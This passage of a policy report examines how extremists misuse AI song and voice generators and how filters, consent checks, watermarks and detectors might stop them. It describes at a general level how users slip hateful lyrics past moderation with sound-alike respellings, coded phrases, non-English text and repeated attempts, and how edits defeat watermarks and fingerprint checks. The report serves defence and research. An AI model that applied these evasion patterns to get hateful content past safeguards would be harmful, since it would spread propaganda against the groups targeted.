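All four companies are more precise about copyright than about hate. ElevenLabs lists seven kinds of forbidden reference to existing music but doesn't define hate speech in its music terms. One obvious reason is legal liability. Constantin reported that on 31 July 2026 a Munich court held Suno responsible for songs that infringed copyright, rejecting the argument that users were to blame because their prompts were complicated. Suno can still appeal. Copyrighted lyrics are also easier to define than hateful ones, because a company can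 compare a request with a database of existing songs.

### Respelled words

A text filter checks how lyrics are spelled rather than how they sound, and English has many ways to spell the same sound. "Ice cream" and "I scream" are nearly identical when sung, although they have no words in common. A user can get a forbidden word into a song with a spelling that the filter doesn't recognise but the artificial voice pronounces the same way.

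Extremists quickly found ways to evade lyric filters. ActiveFence, a company that helps online platforms with moderation, noticed more discussion of these methods in hateful online communities from March 2024. Wiggers then tested several sound-alike spellings on the two leading generators. Suno accepted all of them, and Udio blocked some. Lopes found 4chan users using sound-alike spellings later that year.

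Those tests are about two years old, and the companies may have improved their hate filters since. heise online's *Suno* describes a more recent test of Suno's copyright filter, in which The Verge, a technology magazine, submitted the lyrics of existing songs in 2026. Suno blocked exact copies, but small spelling changes were often enough to get the lyrics through. A copyright filter can compare a request with the original lyrics. A hate filter has no original to compare against, so it is unlikely to catch respelled words more reliably. However, the test came before Suno's changes in August, and the company may use separate software for hate.

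The problem gets worse as models sing more accurately, because a respelled slur is useless to an extremist if the voice mangles it. LeVo was trained to sing the supplied words accurately, as most users would want, but a model that does this well will also sing a respelled slur clearly.

Filters could compare sounds as well as letters by converting lyrics into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, and checking these against the phonemes of forbidden words. This would catch many respellings, including some that split a forbidden word across two others. It would also flag harmless words that sound like slurs, and accents make matching harder.

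A language model could help because respelled lyrics often look strange. A line that makes no sense as written but becomes an insult when read aloud is suspicious. Users could respond by choosing real words that fit the line, but that takes more skill and limits what they can write. Lopes recommends that companies employ teams to predict new spellings and study the prompts that got past the filter. The teams would have to keep doing this because forum users share whatever succeeds.

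### Coded language, other languages and clean lyrics

Coded language is harder to filter because the words are already correct English. Some of the terms Lopes found on 4chan are everyday nouns, and a filter that banned them would also block many children's songs. Their extremist meaning depends on who is singing and who is listening. ADL describes a user of the forum Kiwi Farms who got a white supremacist phrase into a song by presenting it as the name of something harmless. A language model that recognized the phrase might have refused the request, or it might have allowed the phrase because of the explanation.

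ADL suggests that Suno make users' prompts public, which could help outsiders understand coded lyrics. It would also give extremists a searchable collection of prompts that worked. Giving only vetted researchers access would keep most of the benefit with much less risk.

Filters can also be weaker in some languages than in others. Suno could sing in more than 50 languages by late 2024, according to Lopes. Some of the terrorist propaganda songs that ActiveFence found used Arabic euphemisms, or Arabic words in the Latin alphabet, and the generators' filters missed them. Wiggers presumes that the filters were weak in Arabic generally, which is plausible, though a euphemism can defeat an English filter too. ADL's German example is stronger evidence, because ADL doesn't mention any attempt to disguise the words. A 4chan user made a Suno song with a notorious xenophobic slogan that had recently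 been in the news and that any German moderator would have recognised.

A company that relies on word lists needs one for each language, maintained by people who know its slang. Classifiers also need examples in each language. Language models have an advantage because they learn from text in many languages, but they are usually less reliable in languages with little written material online. Extremists could want propaganda in the same languages that filters handle poorly. For example, a generator that can sing in Indonesian but filters Indonesian lyrics poorly could be very useful to Islamic State supporters in Indonesia.

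Google's Lyria 3.5 also accepts up to ten images with a prompt, so a filter has to interpret pictures as well as words. 4chan users already give chatbots memes as inspiration for lyrics, and Lopes describes a public archive of more than 170,000 hateful images they can use.

None of this helps with songs whose lyrics are unobjectionable. One of the 4chan users who listen only to their own creations chooses themes of "honor, duty, love, and sorrow", which are also common in country music and songs about war. If his songs serve a racist movement, it is because of where he posts them and what he says about them. A lyric filter strict enough to stop them would also block so many harmless songs that the service would be useless to nearly everyone else.

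### Checking what the voice sings

A service can check the recording as well as the text before giving the user the song. Software separates the voice from the instruments and transcribes the singing. The service then runs the transcript through a word list, classifier or language model, and can also compare it with the lyrics the user supplied.

This check would catch many respelled slurs, because transcription software normally produces standard spellings. It would also cover words that the music model wrote itself and songs that began with an image or a recording. Google already checks finished songs against existing content to protect copyright, according to The Decoder's *Google brings AI music generation to Gemini with Lyria 3*. Suno apparently checked material when users uploaded it but not when they exported a song, heise online reported in 2026.

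The weak point is the transcription. Researchers measure its accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually sung

Good transcription software gets only a few words in a hundred wrong when speech is clearly recorded. In academic tests between 2022 and 2024, it typically got between a fifth and a third of the words wrong in pop songs with full accompaniment. Newer software is probably more accurate, and artificial voices may be easier to transcribe than the human singers in those tests.

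Speech recognition software struggles with singing because singers stretch vowels over several notes, swallow consonants and shift the stress to fit the tune. Drums and guitars cover part of the voice, and backing singers may sing different words. Screamed metal and very fast rap are hard even for people to follow without a lyric sheet. During long instrumental passages, the software sometimes produces words that nobody sang.

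An error rate of 25 percent would mean about 50 mistakes in a song of 200 words, but the filter needs to catch a forbidden word only once. George Burdi's example was a slogan that occurred eight times in a song. If the software had a one-in-four chance of missing it each time, and the misses were independent, it would miss all eight in only one of about 65,000 songs. In practice the misses are not independent, because a chorus repeats the same voice, tune and backing, so software that gets a word wrong once will often get it wrong every time. A slur that occurs once in a noisy verse is even easier to miss.

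Transcription can also fail when a user replaces a slur with a harmless word that sounds identical, since the transcript may contain the harmless word. Because the service already has the lyrics, it can check whether a particular stretch of singing matches the sound of a particular slur, which is a narrower task than transcribing an unknown recording. A language model can then judge which of the two words a listener would understand in that line.

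Transcribing every song would add cost and delay, and many songs are never downloaded or shared. A company could instead check songs when users download them, make them public or share a link. Coded language would still be ambiguous, even in a perfect transcript.

### A hundred hateful songs in a million

Hateful songs are probably a small proportion of what people generate, and this makes even an accurate filter wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose that users make a million songs, of which 100 are hateful. A filter catches 95 percent of the hateful songs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It therefore flags 95 hateful songs and 9,999 harmless ones:

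share of flags that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) = 95 ÷ 10,094 ≈ 0.9%

If the service automatically blocks every flagged song, it frustrates about 105 innocent users for each hateful song it stops, assuming one song per user. If staff instead listen to each flagged song for two minutes, the review takes about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person.

Catching more hateful songs barely improves the accuracy of a filter's flags. Even if the filter caught all 100 hateful songs, only 1 percent of its flags would be correct. Wrongly flagging fewer harmless songs helps much more. If the filter flagged 0.1 percent of harmless songs, it would raise about 1,095 flags, and nearly 9 percent would be correct. At 0.01 percent, about half would be correct. But companies often reduce wrongful flags by raising the threshold, which lets more hateful songs through.

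Human review acts as a second filter. Suppose reviewers judge 95 percent of flagged songs correctly, whether hateful or harmless. They would confirm about 90 hateful songs and wrongly confirm about 500 harmless ones, so about 15 percent of the blocked songs would be hateful. Reviewers who hear hundreds of harmless songs for every few hateful ones may also become careless. A language model could do some of this work more cheaply, but it would help less if it made the same mistakes as the first filter.

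Reviewers can use account history to decide where to look first. Suppose that 1,040 of the million songs come from accounts with a confirmed violation, and 40 of those songs are hateful. The original filter would flag 38 of these 40 and 10 of the other 1,000. Nearly four in five of these flags would be correct, and a reviewer could check all 48 in under two hours. The other 60 hateful songs would come from accounts with a clean record, whose songs would produce more than 10,000 flags.

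| Approach | Songs flagged or blocked | Hateful songs among them | Share that are right | Hateful songs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% | 5 |
| Original filter, then human review | about 590 | about 90 | 15% | about 10 |
| Only accounts with a confirmed violation | 48 | 38 | 79% | 62 |
| Wrongful flags cut to 0.1% | about 1,095 | 95 | 9% | 5 |
| Wrongful flags cut to 0.01%, but only 70% of hateful songs caught | about 170 | 70 | 41% | 30 |

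The result also depends heavily on how many songs are hateful. If 10,000 of the million were hateful, 49 percent of the songs flagged by the original filter would be hateful. A company can therefore make its flags much more accurate by concentrating on groups of songs where hate is more common, such as songs that people have reported or that users share through known extremist channels.

A 95 percent catch rate also applies only to a single attempt, so a user who makes 14 independent attempts has a better than even chance of getting at least one song through. Real users have better odds than this because they learn from each refusal, so counting failed attempts against an account may be as useful as improving the filter. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) treats an attempt to break the rules as a violation even if it fails. The support page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use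 Policy* warns that repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a user's whole Google account, which many people would mind losing much more than a music subscription.

Companies can keep some history of users' behaviour without knowing who they are. Music Arena scrambles visitors' internet addresses in a way that can't be reversed but gives the same result each time, so its operators can link several requests to one visitor and detect malicious behaviour. But that history is lost when someone changes address or opens a new account. Lopes found that 4chan users often tried several platforms before one produced the song they wanted, and recommends that companies share information and verify users' identities. Identity checks would probably deter some of these users, but they would also force millions of people to prove who they are before making a harmless song.

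### Songs that filters wrongly block

The 9,999 harmless songs in the example would tend to share words or themes with hateful ones, because a filter is most likely to flag such songs, including those that attack racism. A survivor's song may repeat the insults that people shouted at him. A school musical about the rise of the Nazis needs some characters who talk like Nazis, and a satirist who mocks a racist politician will usually exaggerate what the politician says.

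A language model that considers all the lyrics has a reasonable chance of recognising these purposes. But extremists can also call a song satire, and sometimes they do mean it as a joke. 9to5Google noted that Google's policy allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, but doesn't explain how the company decides. Users could call almost any song artistic, so the exception can't be automatic. ElevenLabs promises to consider a song's purpose and circumstances when it reviews a possible violation, which is the right approach but requires someone to do the reviewing.

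Rules against names can also catch harmless songs. Suno may refuse a song because it names a well-known person, which rules out a good deal of political satire. A teacher who asks ElevenLabs for an anti-racist song about Ian Stuart Donaldson breaks its rule against naming artists, living or dead. ElevenLabs also forbids including any song title, but so many ordinary phrases are song titles that a filter could hardly enforce this literally. Stability AI's *Why Was My Prompt Flagged?* explains that flagged prompts for Stable Audio, another music generator, have usually named a real person as a reference for style or inspiration.

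Genre can also affect how people judge lyrics. In *The Threatening Nature of "Rap" Music*, when lyrics were labelled as rap, people judged them more harshly, took them more literally and were more likely to think they needed regulation, according to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. The criminologist Charis Kubrin and her colleagues found this with 126 Americans, and again with 244 people and different lyrics.

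These experiments tested people rather than filters, but classifiers learn from people's labels, so a company could easily build the same bias into its software. The lyricist's supposed race made no significant difference in the experiments, but a filter that is too strict with rap would still affect Black musicians most. Taking lyrics more literally is a particular problem in rap because the genre is full of boasts and invented characters.

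This bias is unusually easy to test in song generators. A company can submit the same lyrics with the style set to rap, country and folk, and compare how often its filter refuses each version. It could also hide the style from the filter, but the filter would then have to treat swearing the same way in every genre. A compromise would be to consider style when judging profanity but not when judging hate, much as Kim and colleagues did.

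Wrongful blocks are also harder to notice than missed songs, because they leave no recording to find. Researchers at the University of Chicago examined the policies of 14 generative AI tools and found that few explained how to appeal a moderation decision. Suno, Google and ElevenLabs now offer appeals, but Google's process covers restricted accounts, not individual refusals. Most people whose harmless song is blocked will probably change a few words and try again. Their activity may then look much like that of someone trying to get a slur past the filter if the system counts failed attempts.

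## What can controls on voices and musical styles prevent?

Some propaganda gets much of its appeal from the voice that delivers it. Battle nasheeds in the voices of cartoon characters, or a racist song in Taylor Swift's, probably attract people who would ignore the same words from an unknown singer. Companies restrict whose voice users can copy and which artists a song can imitate, but they do so mainly to protect people from impersonation, so the restrictions are not well suited to stopping extremist songs.

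### How voice cloning works

Cloning software turns a short recording of someone's voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures features such as timbre and accent. A speech or song model then combines the embedding with new words to produce audio that sounds like that person. The model has already learned from many other voices how speech varies, so a short sample is enough. Suno's *Voices* requires at least 15 seconds. If the recording includes music, Suno automatically separates out the voice. To translate a speech, software transcribes and translates the original, then generates the translation in the cloned voice.

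Embeddings can also help a service check whose voice it has received. A standard measure compares two embeddings, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

A service can compare two voice recordings and calculate a similarity score, which is close to 1 when the voices are very alike. It can check consent by requiring a high score between the uploaded voice and the voice of the person at the microphone. It can also protect particular people by keeping a list of their voices and refusing any upload that is too similar to one of them. Companies rarely publish their exact methods or error rates.

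### Proof of consent

Suno shows the user a short phrase to read aloud. It checks that the user said those words and that the speaker is the person singing in the uploaded recording. The user must also be at least 18 and tick a box to confirm that they have the rights to the voice.

Many services have required much less. In 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six companies it examined failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami described what each one required.

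| Service | Proof of consent | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT, Lovo | A ticked box | 2025 | NBC Miami |
| Resemble AI | A live recording, which the testers easily got around | 2025 | NBC Miami |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement, which is harder to fake | 2025 | NBC Miami |
| Suno Voices | A spoken phrase that matches the uploaded voice, and a ticked box | 2026 | Suno |

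According to ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company now requires technological verification for its Professional Voice Cloning tool. The document doesn't mention the same requirement for simpler cloning. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, by the AI model host Hugging Face, recommends that speakers name the model they are agreeing to and say a new sentence directly into a microphone. It acknowledges that a determined person could still fake this.

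Consent to a voice profile also doesn't cover every later use of the voice. Only the owner can create songs with a Suno voice, but according to Suno's *Voices FAQ*, the voice can appear in other people's creations if the owner shares a song and allows remixes. Someone who recorded a love song might then hear their voice in a song they would never have agreed to make.

A consent check does not stop propagandists who use their own voices. A far-right activist could read the phrase Suno asks users to read, pass the check, and then generate songs in his own voice in styles he could not sing himself.

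### Lists of protected voices

A list of protected voices doesn't depend on the user's honesty or the speaker's cooperation. ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* describes a safeguard that detects and blocks clones of prominent public figures. The company has widened its policy, which previously covered political figures, including those in American and British elections.

Some evidence suggests that such lists help. Value the Markets' *Tests find AI tools readily create election lies from the voices of well-known political leaders*, a republished news agency story, reported on a 2024 test of several cloning tools. Only ElevenLabs blocked clones of American and British politicians. Speechify and PlayHT produced believable fakes in all 40 of their test runs.

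Longer lists of protected voices cause more mistakes. Suppose, as an invented figure, that an ordinary person's voice has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly matching any one protected voice. If the matches are independent, a list of 1,000 people would block about 1 in 100 ordinary users, and a list of 20 would block about 1 in 5,000. A company could therefore protect a few notorious voices while blocking few ordinary users, but protecting every singer and politician would be much harder.

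### Hitler's speeches in English

The best-documented extremist use of voice cloning is for speeches, many of them set to music. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism, found hundreds of videos of Hitler's speeches translated into English with AI (*Content glorifying Hitler surges online amid growing historical revisionism*, 2024). The videos were on X, YouTube, TikTok and Instagram, and some dated from January 2024.

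On TikTok, the clips typically lasted 20 to 30 seconds and had background music. Media Matters (2024), an American media watchdog, found many were poorly translated and set to slow instrumental beats. One showed Hitler from behind and suggested he had not wanted to attack anyone. It had more than a million views before TikTok removed it.

ISD's figure of over 50 million views covers both these AI-generated videos and other posts that glorified Hitler or questioned his intentions, though GNET cites it for the AI-generated videos alone. Nine of the most popular AI-translated items had nearly 20 million views in total. One post on X had 7.9 million, seven YouTube videos had 6.9 million between them, and one Instagram video had 4.9 million.

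How long the clips stayed online depended mostly on the platform:

- **TikTok** had removed all the videos ISD identified by the time it published its findings, but often after hundreds of thousands of views. Users kept reposting one of them, most recently on 21 October 2025.
- **YouTube** left some of the speeches up for months. It removed several in October 2025, after people reported them, including one that had been there for about a year.
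- **Instagram** left up clips whose captions stated that the speaker was Hitler, without any warning, when ISD looked in 2024.
- **X** still had the post with 7.9 million views in October 2025, about 20 months after it appeared.

WIRED reported that some of the audio apparently came from a YouTube channel called Time Unveiled, whose makers said they used ElevenLabs for the cloning. The channel had also posted translated videos of Osama bin Laden, Joseph Stalin and Hideki Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister. That selection makes it look more like a history channel than a neo-Nazi one, although the makers' motives are unclear. Even a conscientious company could have approved such a project, because much of the harm came later, when other people cut out short excerpts and added admiring captions.

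A consent rule doesn't fit copies of Hitler's voice, because it is meant to protect the person whose voice is copied, and he is not the person who needs protecting. Nobody can ask him for consent, and it would be absurd to let his heirs decide. A ticked consent box shows only that the user claims to have the necessary rights.

A check like Suno's, which requires a voice's owner to read a new phrase aloud, would block a clone of Hitler's voice only because he is dead. It would also stop a museum from recreating a dead campaigner's voice to read her letters to visitors. People who have lost the ability to speak would fail the check too, and ElevenLabs presents restoring their voices as one of the main benefits of its technology. A company with a strict live check needs another way to approve these uses, probably human review.

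Putting Hitler on a list of protected voices would be a better solution. ElevenLabs has such a list, but its help page doesn't name anyone on it, so it is unclear whether he is included. The stated aim is to prevent misleading content, which doesn't quite describe a clip openly presented as a translation of Hitler. The company also says it is still extending the safeguard to other languages, so it may not yet cover genuine samples of Hitler's voice, which are in German. A short list of mass murderers and terrorist leaders, with exceptions for documentary makers who apply, would address the problem directly.

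Blocking clones of Hitler's voice wouldn't stop people from sharing his speeches in English, since anyone could have a stock voice read the same translation, and English texts were available long before AI. The cloned voice may still have mattered a good deal. Some posts claimed that somebody had deliberately kept the speeches untranslated, and hearing Hitler apparently speak English makes that story more exciting than reading a transcript would. ISD found that more than half of the 16,000 comments under one YouTube video seemed to praise the speech. Those commenters may have admired Hitler already, so the comments don't show how many people the voice persuaded.

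### Can a service block an extremist genre?

Oi!, a rough, working-class style of British punk, is an obvious candidate for blocking because many people associate it with racist skinheads. But in *The Origins of White Power Music*, Windle and Schenk (2024) found almost no racist or fascist lyrics in the 268 Oi! songs they examined. Some Oi! musicians and fans were active on the far right, but many others took action against racism.

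Even if three of the 268 songs had been racist, a ban on the genre would have blocked 265 others. Windle and Schenk argue that white power music is parasitical because it feeds on larger music scenes and often harms them. A genre ban would punish the scene that the racists had exploited. Windle and Schenk also suggest that portrayals of Oi! as racist may reflect prejudice against the working class.

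Blocking musical styles associated with extremism would miss most extremist songs. AI-generated examples already include country, dance music, drill and sentimental ballads, and extremists can switch styles by changing a few words in a prompt. There is also little to detect in the sound itself. The white power songs in LaMarre and colleagues' experiment sounded much like mainstream rock apart from the lyrics. Blocking nasheeds would be even worse, because most are devotional and the block would mainly stop Muslims from making religious music.

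A few genre labels are extremist in themselves. A company could block requests to its song generator for "National Socialist black metal", for example, because hardly anyone would ask for that innocently. But the same user could then ask for black metal, which is an ordinary request. The block would stop only careless people, though it might also give the company a reason to look more closely at the lyrics they submit next.

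### Known bands and close copies

A narrower option is to block the names of known extremist bands. Most of what this requires is already in place, since ElevenLabs, Google and Stability AI restrict requests that refer to particular artists. Moises, a music software company, says in *Can I prompt AI Studio with an artist or song name* that it trained its models without the names of artists, songs or albums, so the models don't recognise them.

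An advantage of Moises's method is that users can't get around it by respelling a name, because the model never learned to associate the name with a sound. But none of these methods prevents a user from describing a band's sound, and Stability AI recommends such descriptions.

Blocking extremist bands' names with a simple word list would also block some harmless songs, because some of the names have innocent meanings. Bound for Glory is also the title of Woody Guthrie's autobiography, and Prussian Blue is a pigment.

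Checking uploaded recordings is more promising. A service can compare an upload with a database of audio fingerprints, compact signatures that identify copies of particular recordings. Suno checks what users submit against existing recordings and lyrics. Heise online reported that small changes to a recording were often enough to defeat that check in a 2026 test by The Verge. According to AIChief's account of the same test, songs by several independent artists passed without any changes.

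That second result matters more for extremist music, because white power bands usually record for tiny labels and their songs may well be missing from databases built to protect commercial catalogues. A company could add the songs with help from organisations that collect such music. This would stop someone from uploading a Skrewdriver track and asking for a new song in the same voice, with almost no effect on innocent users. Suno has also promised better fingerprinting since the test.

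Catching looser imitations is much harder. When training the original LeVo, Lei and colleagues used software that scores how closely a generated song resembles a reference recording, and counted a score of at least 0.75 as a good match. A company could compare finished songs with known white power recordings the same way. But those recordings sound so much like other rock that the software would probably flag a lot of ordinary rock too.

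It is also uncertain how much such imitations would help a movement. If Pieslak is right that authenticity is important, committed white supremacists would have little use for a fake Skrewdriver song. Newcomers who had never heard the band might like it, but they would like any other catchy song just as much.

### Why these controls protect artists first

Much of the attention to artists comes from lawsuits and licensing deals. Sony, Universal and Warner sued Suno and Udio in 2024 over the recordings used to train their models. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Opened a Music Store While Taylor Swift Lawyered Up* describes ElevenLabs' licensing strategy as a direct response to the legal backlash.

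ElevenLabs launched its music generator in August 2025 with licences from Merlin and Kobalt, which represent independent labels and songwriters. Music Business Worldwide noted at the time that its terms already included a list of forbidden prompts. In an email about the deal, reported by Radio X, Kobalt promised "no identifiable soundalikes", no artists' names in the output, and watermarking and fingerprinting to monitor use. A company that ignored these demands could lose its licence.

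Suno changed even more, retiring its old models as its November 2025 settlement with Warner required, according to Constantin. It trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and data about which songs users preferred. Universal and Sony are still suing, Music Business Worldwide reported in September 2026, and the publisher Round Hill Music is seeking damages that it says could reach a billion dollars. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists have filed a proposed class action over the use of their names and likenesses.

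People whom a racist song insults have no comparable leverage, because they usually own nothing that the song copies and aren't party to any licence. So the companies have much stronger financial reasons to recognise an imitation of a famous singer than to recognise a new song that calls for deportations.

None of these controls stops an invented singer with original tunes, such as Danny Bones. Name blocks may even have made such singers more attractive, since a service that refuses to imitate real singers can still generate invented ones.

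Licensing could still give hate filters some of the commercial importance that copyright already has. Suno's new models let users make music inspired by the work of participating artists, according to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*. Few of those artists would want their sound in a song that praises Hitler. Their labels could refuse to renew the licence without effective hate filters and regular evidence that they work.

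### Open-weight models

Consent checks and name blocks don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Leaving artists' names out of the training data still offers some protection, but anyone with the model's files and some skill can train it further on recordings of their choice.

The quality of these models therefore matters a great deal. Open models that turn lyrics into songs appeared in 2025, within a year of the commercial products, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), and have improved quickly since. In *LeVo 2* (2026), Lei, Zhang and colleagues asked 20 music professionals to rate 100 Chinese and 100 English songs from each of nine models from 1 to 10, and measured how often the voice sang the wrong phonemes.

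| Model | Open weights? | Overall musicality | Phoneme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno v5 | No | 5.72 | 12.4% |
| Mureka v8 | No | 5.69 | 10.0% |
| LeVo 2 | Yes | 5.48 | 8.6% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | No | 5.22 | 7.8% |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | Yes | 4.76 | 19.4% |
| LeVo | Yes | 3.71 | 13.6% |
| YuE | Yes | 3.05 | 20.1% |

The first LeVo was two points behind Suno v5, and LeVo 2 is a quarter of a point behind. LeVo 2's vocals also follow the supplied lyrics more accurately than Suno v5's did, which is what a propagandist needs most. Its main components have just under five billion parameters, which take up about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a good gaming computer could probably run it.

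These scores warrant a little scepticism, because developers tend to do well in their own tests. In 2025 Lei and colleagues rated the first LeVo as competitive with leading commercial systems, but it looks far behind them in the LeVo 2 test. *ACE-Step 1.5* (2026) places its own model between Suno v4.5 and v5 in blind comparisons, whereas the professionals in the LeVo 2 test rated it almost a point below v5. *CMI-RewardBench* (March 2026) compared many music models and concluded that the gap between open and closed models "remains large", though it came out before LeVo 2. Suno has also replaced v5 with v6, so its lead may have grown again.

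Still, propagandists don't need the best model. The Russian artillery song was made with 2024 technology and got two million views, and today's open models are probably at least as good. A listener on a phone is unlikely to care about a quarter-point difference. However, these tests cover songs and don't measure how closely an open model can copy a particular person's voice.

A commercial model's capabilities can remain available after the model is withdrawn. *Muse* (2026), a fully open song generator, was trained on songs that its developers made with Suno v5. Suno retired v5 in September, but people can still use Muse and its released training pipeline. Lei, Zhang and colleagues intend LeVo 2 only for academic research, though they can hardly enforce that once people have the files. The ethical commitments in their paper concern intellectual property.

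Controls on hosted services are still worth having, because most people will choose a website over installing a model. When researchers and reporters have identified the tool used to make an extremist or hostile song, it has usually been Suno or Udio. That may exaggerate the importance of hosted services, since songs made with a locally installed model are harder to trace to a particular tool. A few refusals will often deter a forum user who wants a quick joke, but someone planning a whole album has good reason to spend an afternoon setting up an open model.

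## Can watermarks, labels and detectors trace a generated song?

Few listeners can tell whether AI made a song, let alone which generator. A company can record a song's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether AI made it, by hiding a watermark in the sound or attaching a signed record to the file. If a song has neither, software can look for traces that generators leave by accident.

Watermarks, labels and detectors can all work well on an unaltered file. But people often cut propaganda songs into clips, speed them up, set them to video and upload them again before anyone investigates.

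### Watermarks in the sound

AudioSeal, which Meta released in 2024, is a typical modern watermark. One neural network adds a faint signal to a recording, and a second detects it. During training, software edits the marked recording before the second network receives it, such as by adding noise or converting it to MP3, so the first network learns to produce signals that survive these edits. The detector can also show which parts of a recording carry the mark, which helps when someone has inserted a cloned voice into a genuine speech.

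Google puts a watermark called SynthID in every Lyria song. It converts the audio into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is at each moment, hides the mark in the picture and converts the result back into sound. Gemini users can upload a recording to check for the mark. Google says it survives MP3 compression, added noise and changes of speed, but academic tests mostly use watermarks that anyone can download.

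Those watermarks handle most ordinary editing well. *NeuMark* (2026) found that AudioSeal and another system, WavMark, remained highly competitive after conventional audio processing. Speed changes were a problem for every watermark tested, because they alter the timing that detectors rely on.

Neural codecs, such as the one in LeVo, do much more damage to watermarks. They are designed to keep what people can hear and discard much of the rest, which is where a watermark is embedded. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026), AudioSeal survived only one of five neural codecs, and WavMark also survived only one. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) describes the same weakness. Someone could therefore destroy a watermark accidentally by running a song through an AI tool that uses such a codec.

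Researchers are now trying to put watermarks into the parts of a song that codecs preserve. *MusicMark* (2026) adds the watermark while the model generates the music, making it part of the musical content. In its developers' tests, the detector still recognised the marked songs after every neural codec they tried. However, a company has to build this kind of watermark into its generator, whereas AudioSeal can mark any finished recording.

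### How strict should a detector be?

Even a watermark that survives editing usually loses some of its message, so the detector's designers have to decide how many errors to tolerate. The following example doesn't describe any company's system.

Suppose a watermark carries a fixed message of 32 bits, each a 0 or a 1, and the detector reports a match if at least 28 are right. In an unmarked song, each bit has a 50 percent chance of matching by luck. There are 41,449 ways to get 28 or more right, out of 2³² possible messages:

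chance of a false match = 41,449 ÷ 4,294,967,296 ≈ 1 in 104,000

At that rate, a streaming service that checked 100 million unmarked tracks would wrongly flag about 965 of them. Requiring more matching bits would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more songs whose marks are damaged. The last column below assumes that editing flips each bit with a 10 percent probability.

| Matches required | False alarms in 100 million unmarked tracks | Damaged marks missed |
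|---|---|---|
| 24 of 32 | about 350,000 | 0.3% |
| 26 of 32 | about 27,000 | 4% |
| 28 of 32 | about 965 | 21% |
| 30 of 32 | about 12 | 63% |
| 32 of 32 | almost certainly none | 97% |

If heavier editing flipped a quarter of the watermark's bits, a detector that required 28 matching bits would find only 7 percent of the marked songs.

A longer message reduces both false matches and missed marks. With 64 bits and a threshold of 56 matching bits, a false match would occur about once in 3.6 billion tracks, and the detector would find 81 percent of marks at 10 percent damage. But hiding twice as many bits in the same recording means making each one fainter or risking a mark that people can hear. A whole song has room to repeat the message many times, while a 15-second clip has much less.

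The right threshold depends on what happens after a match. A platform that only adds a small label could accept some false alarms, but police trying to identify a suspect should accept almost none.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a generator finishes a song, it writes a short record that might include the company, the tool and the date. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the audio. The company signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the right software can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the company's public key.

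A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark match, because the chance of one appearing by accident is practically zero, but it is also much easier to lose. The signed record is stored alongside the sound, so it disappears if someone records the song from a loudspeaker, and converting the file will often remove it. If the record survives but the audio has changed, the hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard can sign a new record that refers to the old one, but a propagandist has no reason to use it.

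An investigator can infer almost nothing from a missing record, because most human-made songs don't have one, and neither do most copies of generated songs that have circulated for a long time.

Signed metadata and watermarks make up for each other's weaknesses, so the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) normally requires companies that sign it to use both. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's criteria for metadata. Companies that sign must also provide a detector, usually free and open to the public.

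Someone with a song of unknown origin currently has to try each company's detector in turn. The code gives its signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example with a shared detector or a public signal in the audio showing which detector to use.

### Detectors for unmarked songs

An investigator can't rely on marks alone, since some generators don't add them and some users remove them. Deezer, a French streaming service, has worked extensively on detecting AI songs without a mark.

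One of its methods uses a flaw in how most generators produce sound. They work with a compressed version of the song and then expand it into full audio, which leaves small peaks of energy at predictable frequencies. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (Dugelay, Barand and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pattern depends on the network's design, not on the music used to train it. If that holds generally, an open model trained further on white power recordings would still leave the same peaks.

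One detector averages the strength of each frequency in a song over time, subtracts the smooth background and compares the remaining peaks with a known pattern. This works almost perfectly on unedited songs from Suno v5 and Udio, but changing a song's speed moves all the peaks. After random speed changes, an earlier Deezer detector trained only on unedited songs found fewer than 1 in 100 of the Suno v5 songs.

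Dugelay and colleagues solved this with a logarithmic frequency scale. Playing a song 25 percent faster multiplies every frequency by 1.25, and

log(1.25 × f) = log f + log 1.25

so every peak moves the same distance along the scale and the pattern keeps its shape. The new detector slides the known pattern along the scale until it finds the best match. It found about 98 percent of the sped-up or slowed-down Suno v5 songs, and it can also estimate how much the speed has changed. An investigator could use that estimate to restore the original speed before looking for other copies.

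The extremist Hyperborea memes typically use sped-up pop music, and many TikTok users change the speed of songs for innocent reasons. A detector that fails on sped-up or slowed-down songs would miss a good deal of propaganda whose makers weren't trying to hide anything.

The improved detector still has serious limits. It found only about one in six Suno v5 songs at its normal threshold when software had changed their pitch but not their length, though a different threshold might catch many more. Dugelay and colleagues didn't test it on equalised or compressed audio. It also has to learn each generator's pattern separately. Another detector, SpecTTTra, which had been trained on older songs, found nearly all songs from Suno v3.5 but less than a quarter of those from v5, and Suno has since released v6.

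### Detecting AI from the words

*Double Entendre* (Frohmann, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that depends less on fine details of the audio. Software transcribes the sung lyrics and represents their meaning and style as numbers. Another model analyses how the voice delivers the words. A small network then combines both results to predict whether AI wrote the lyrics.
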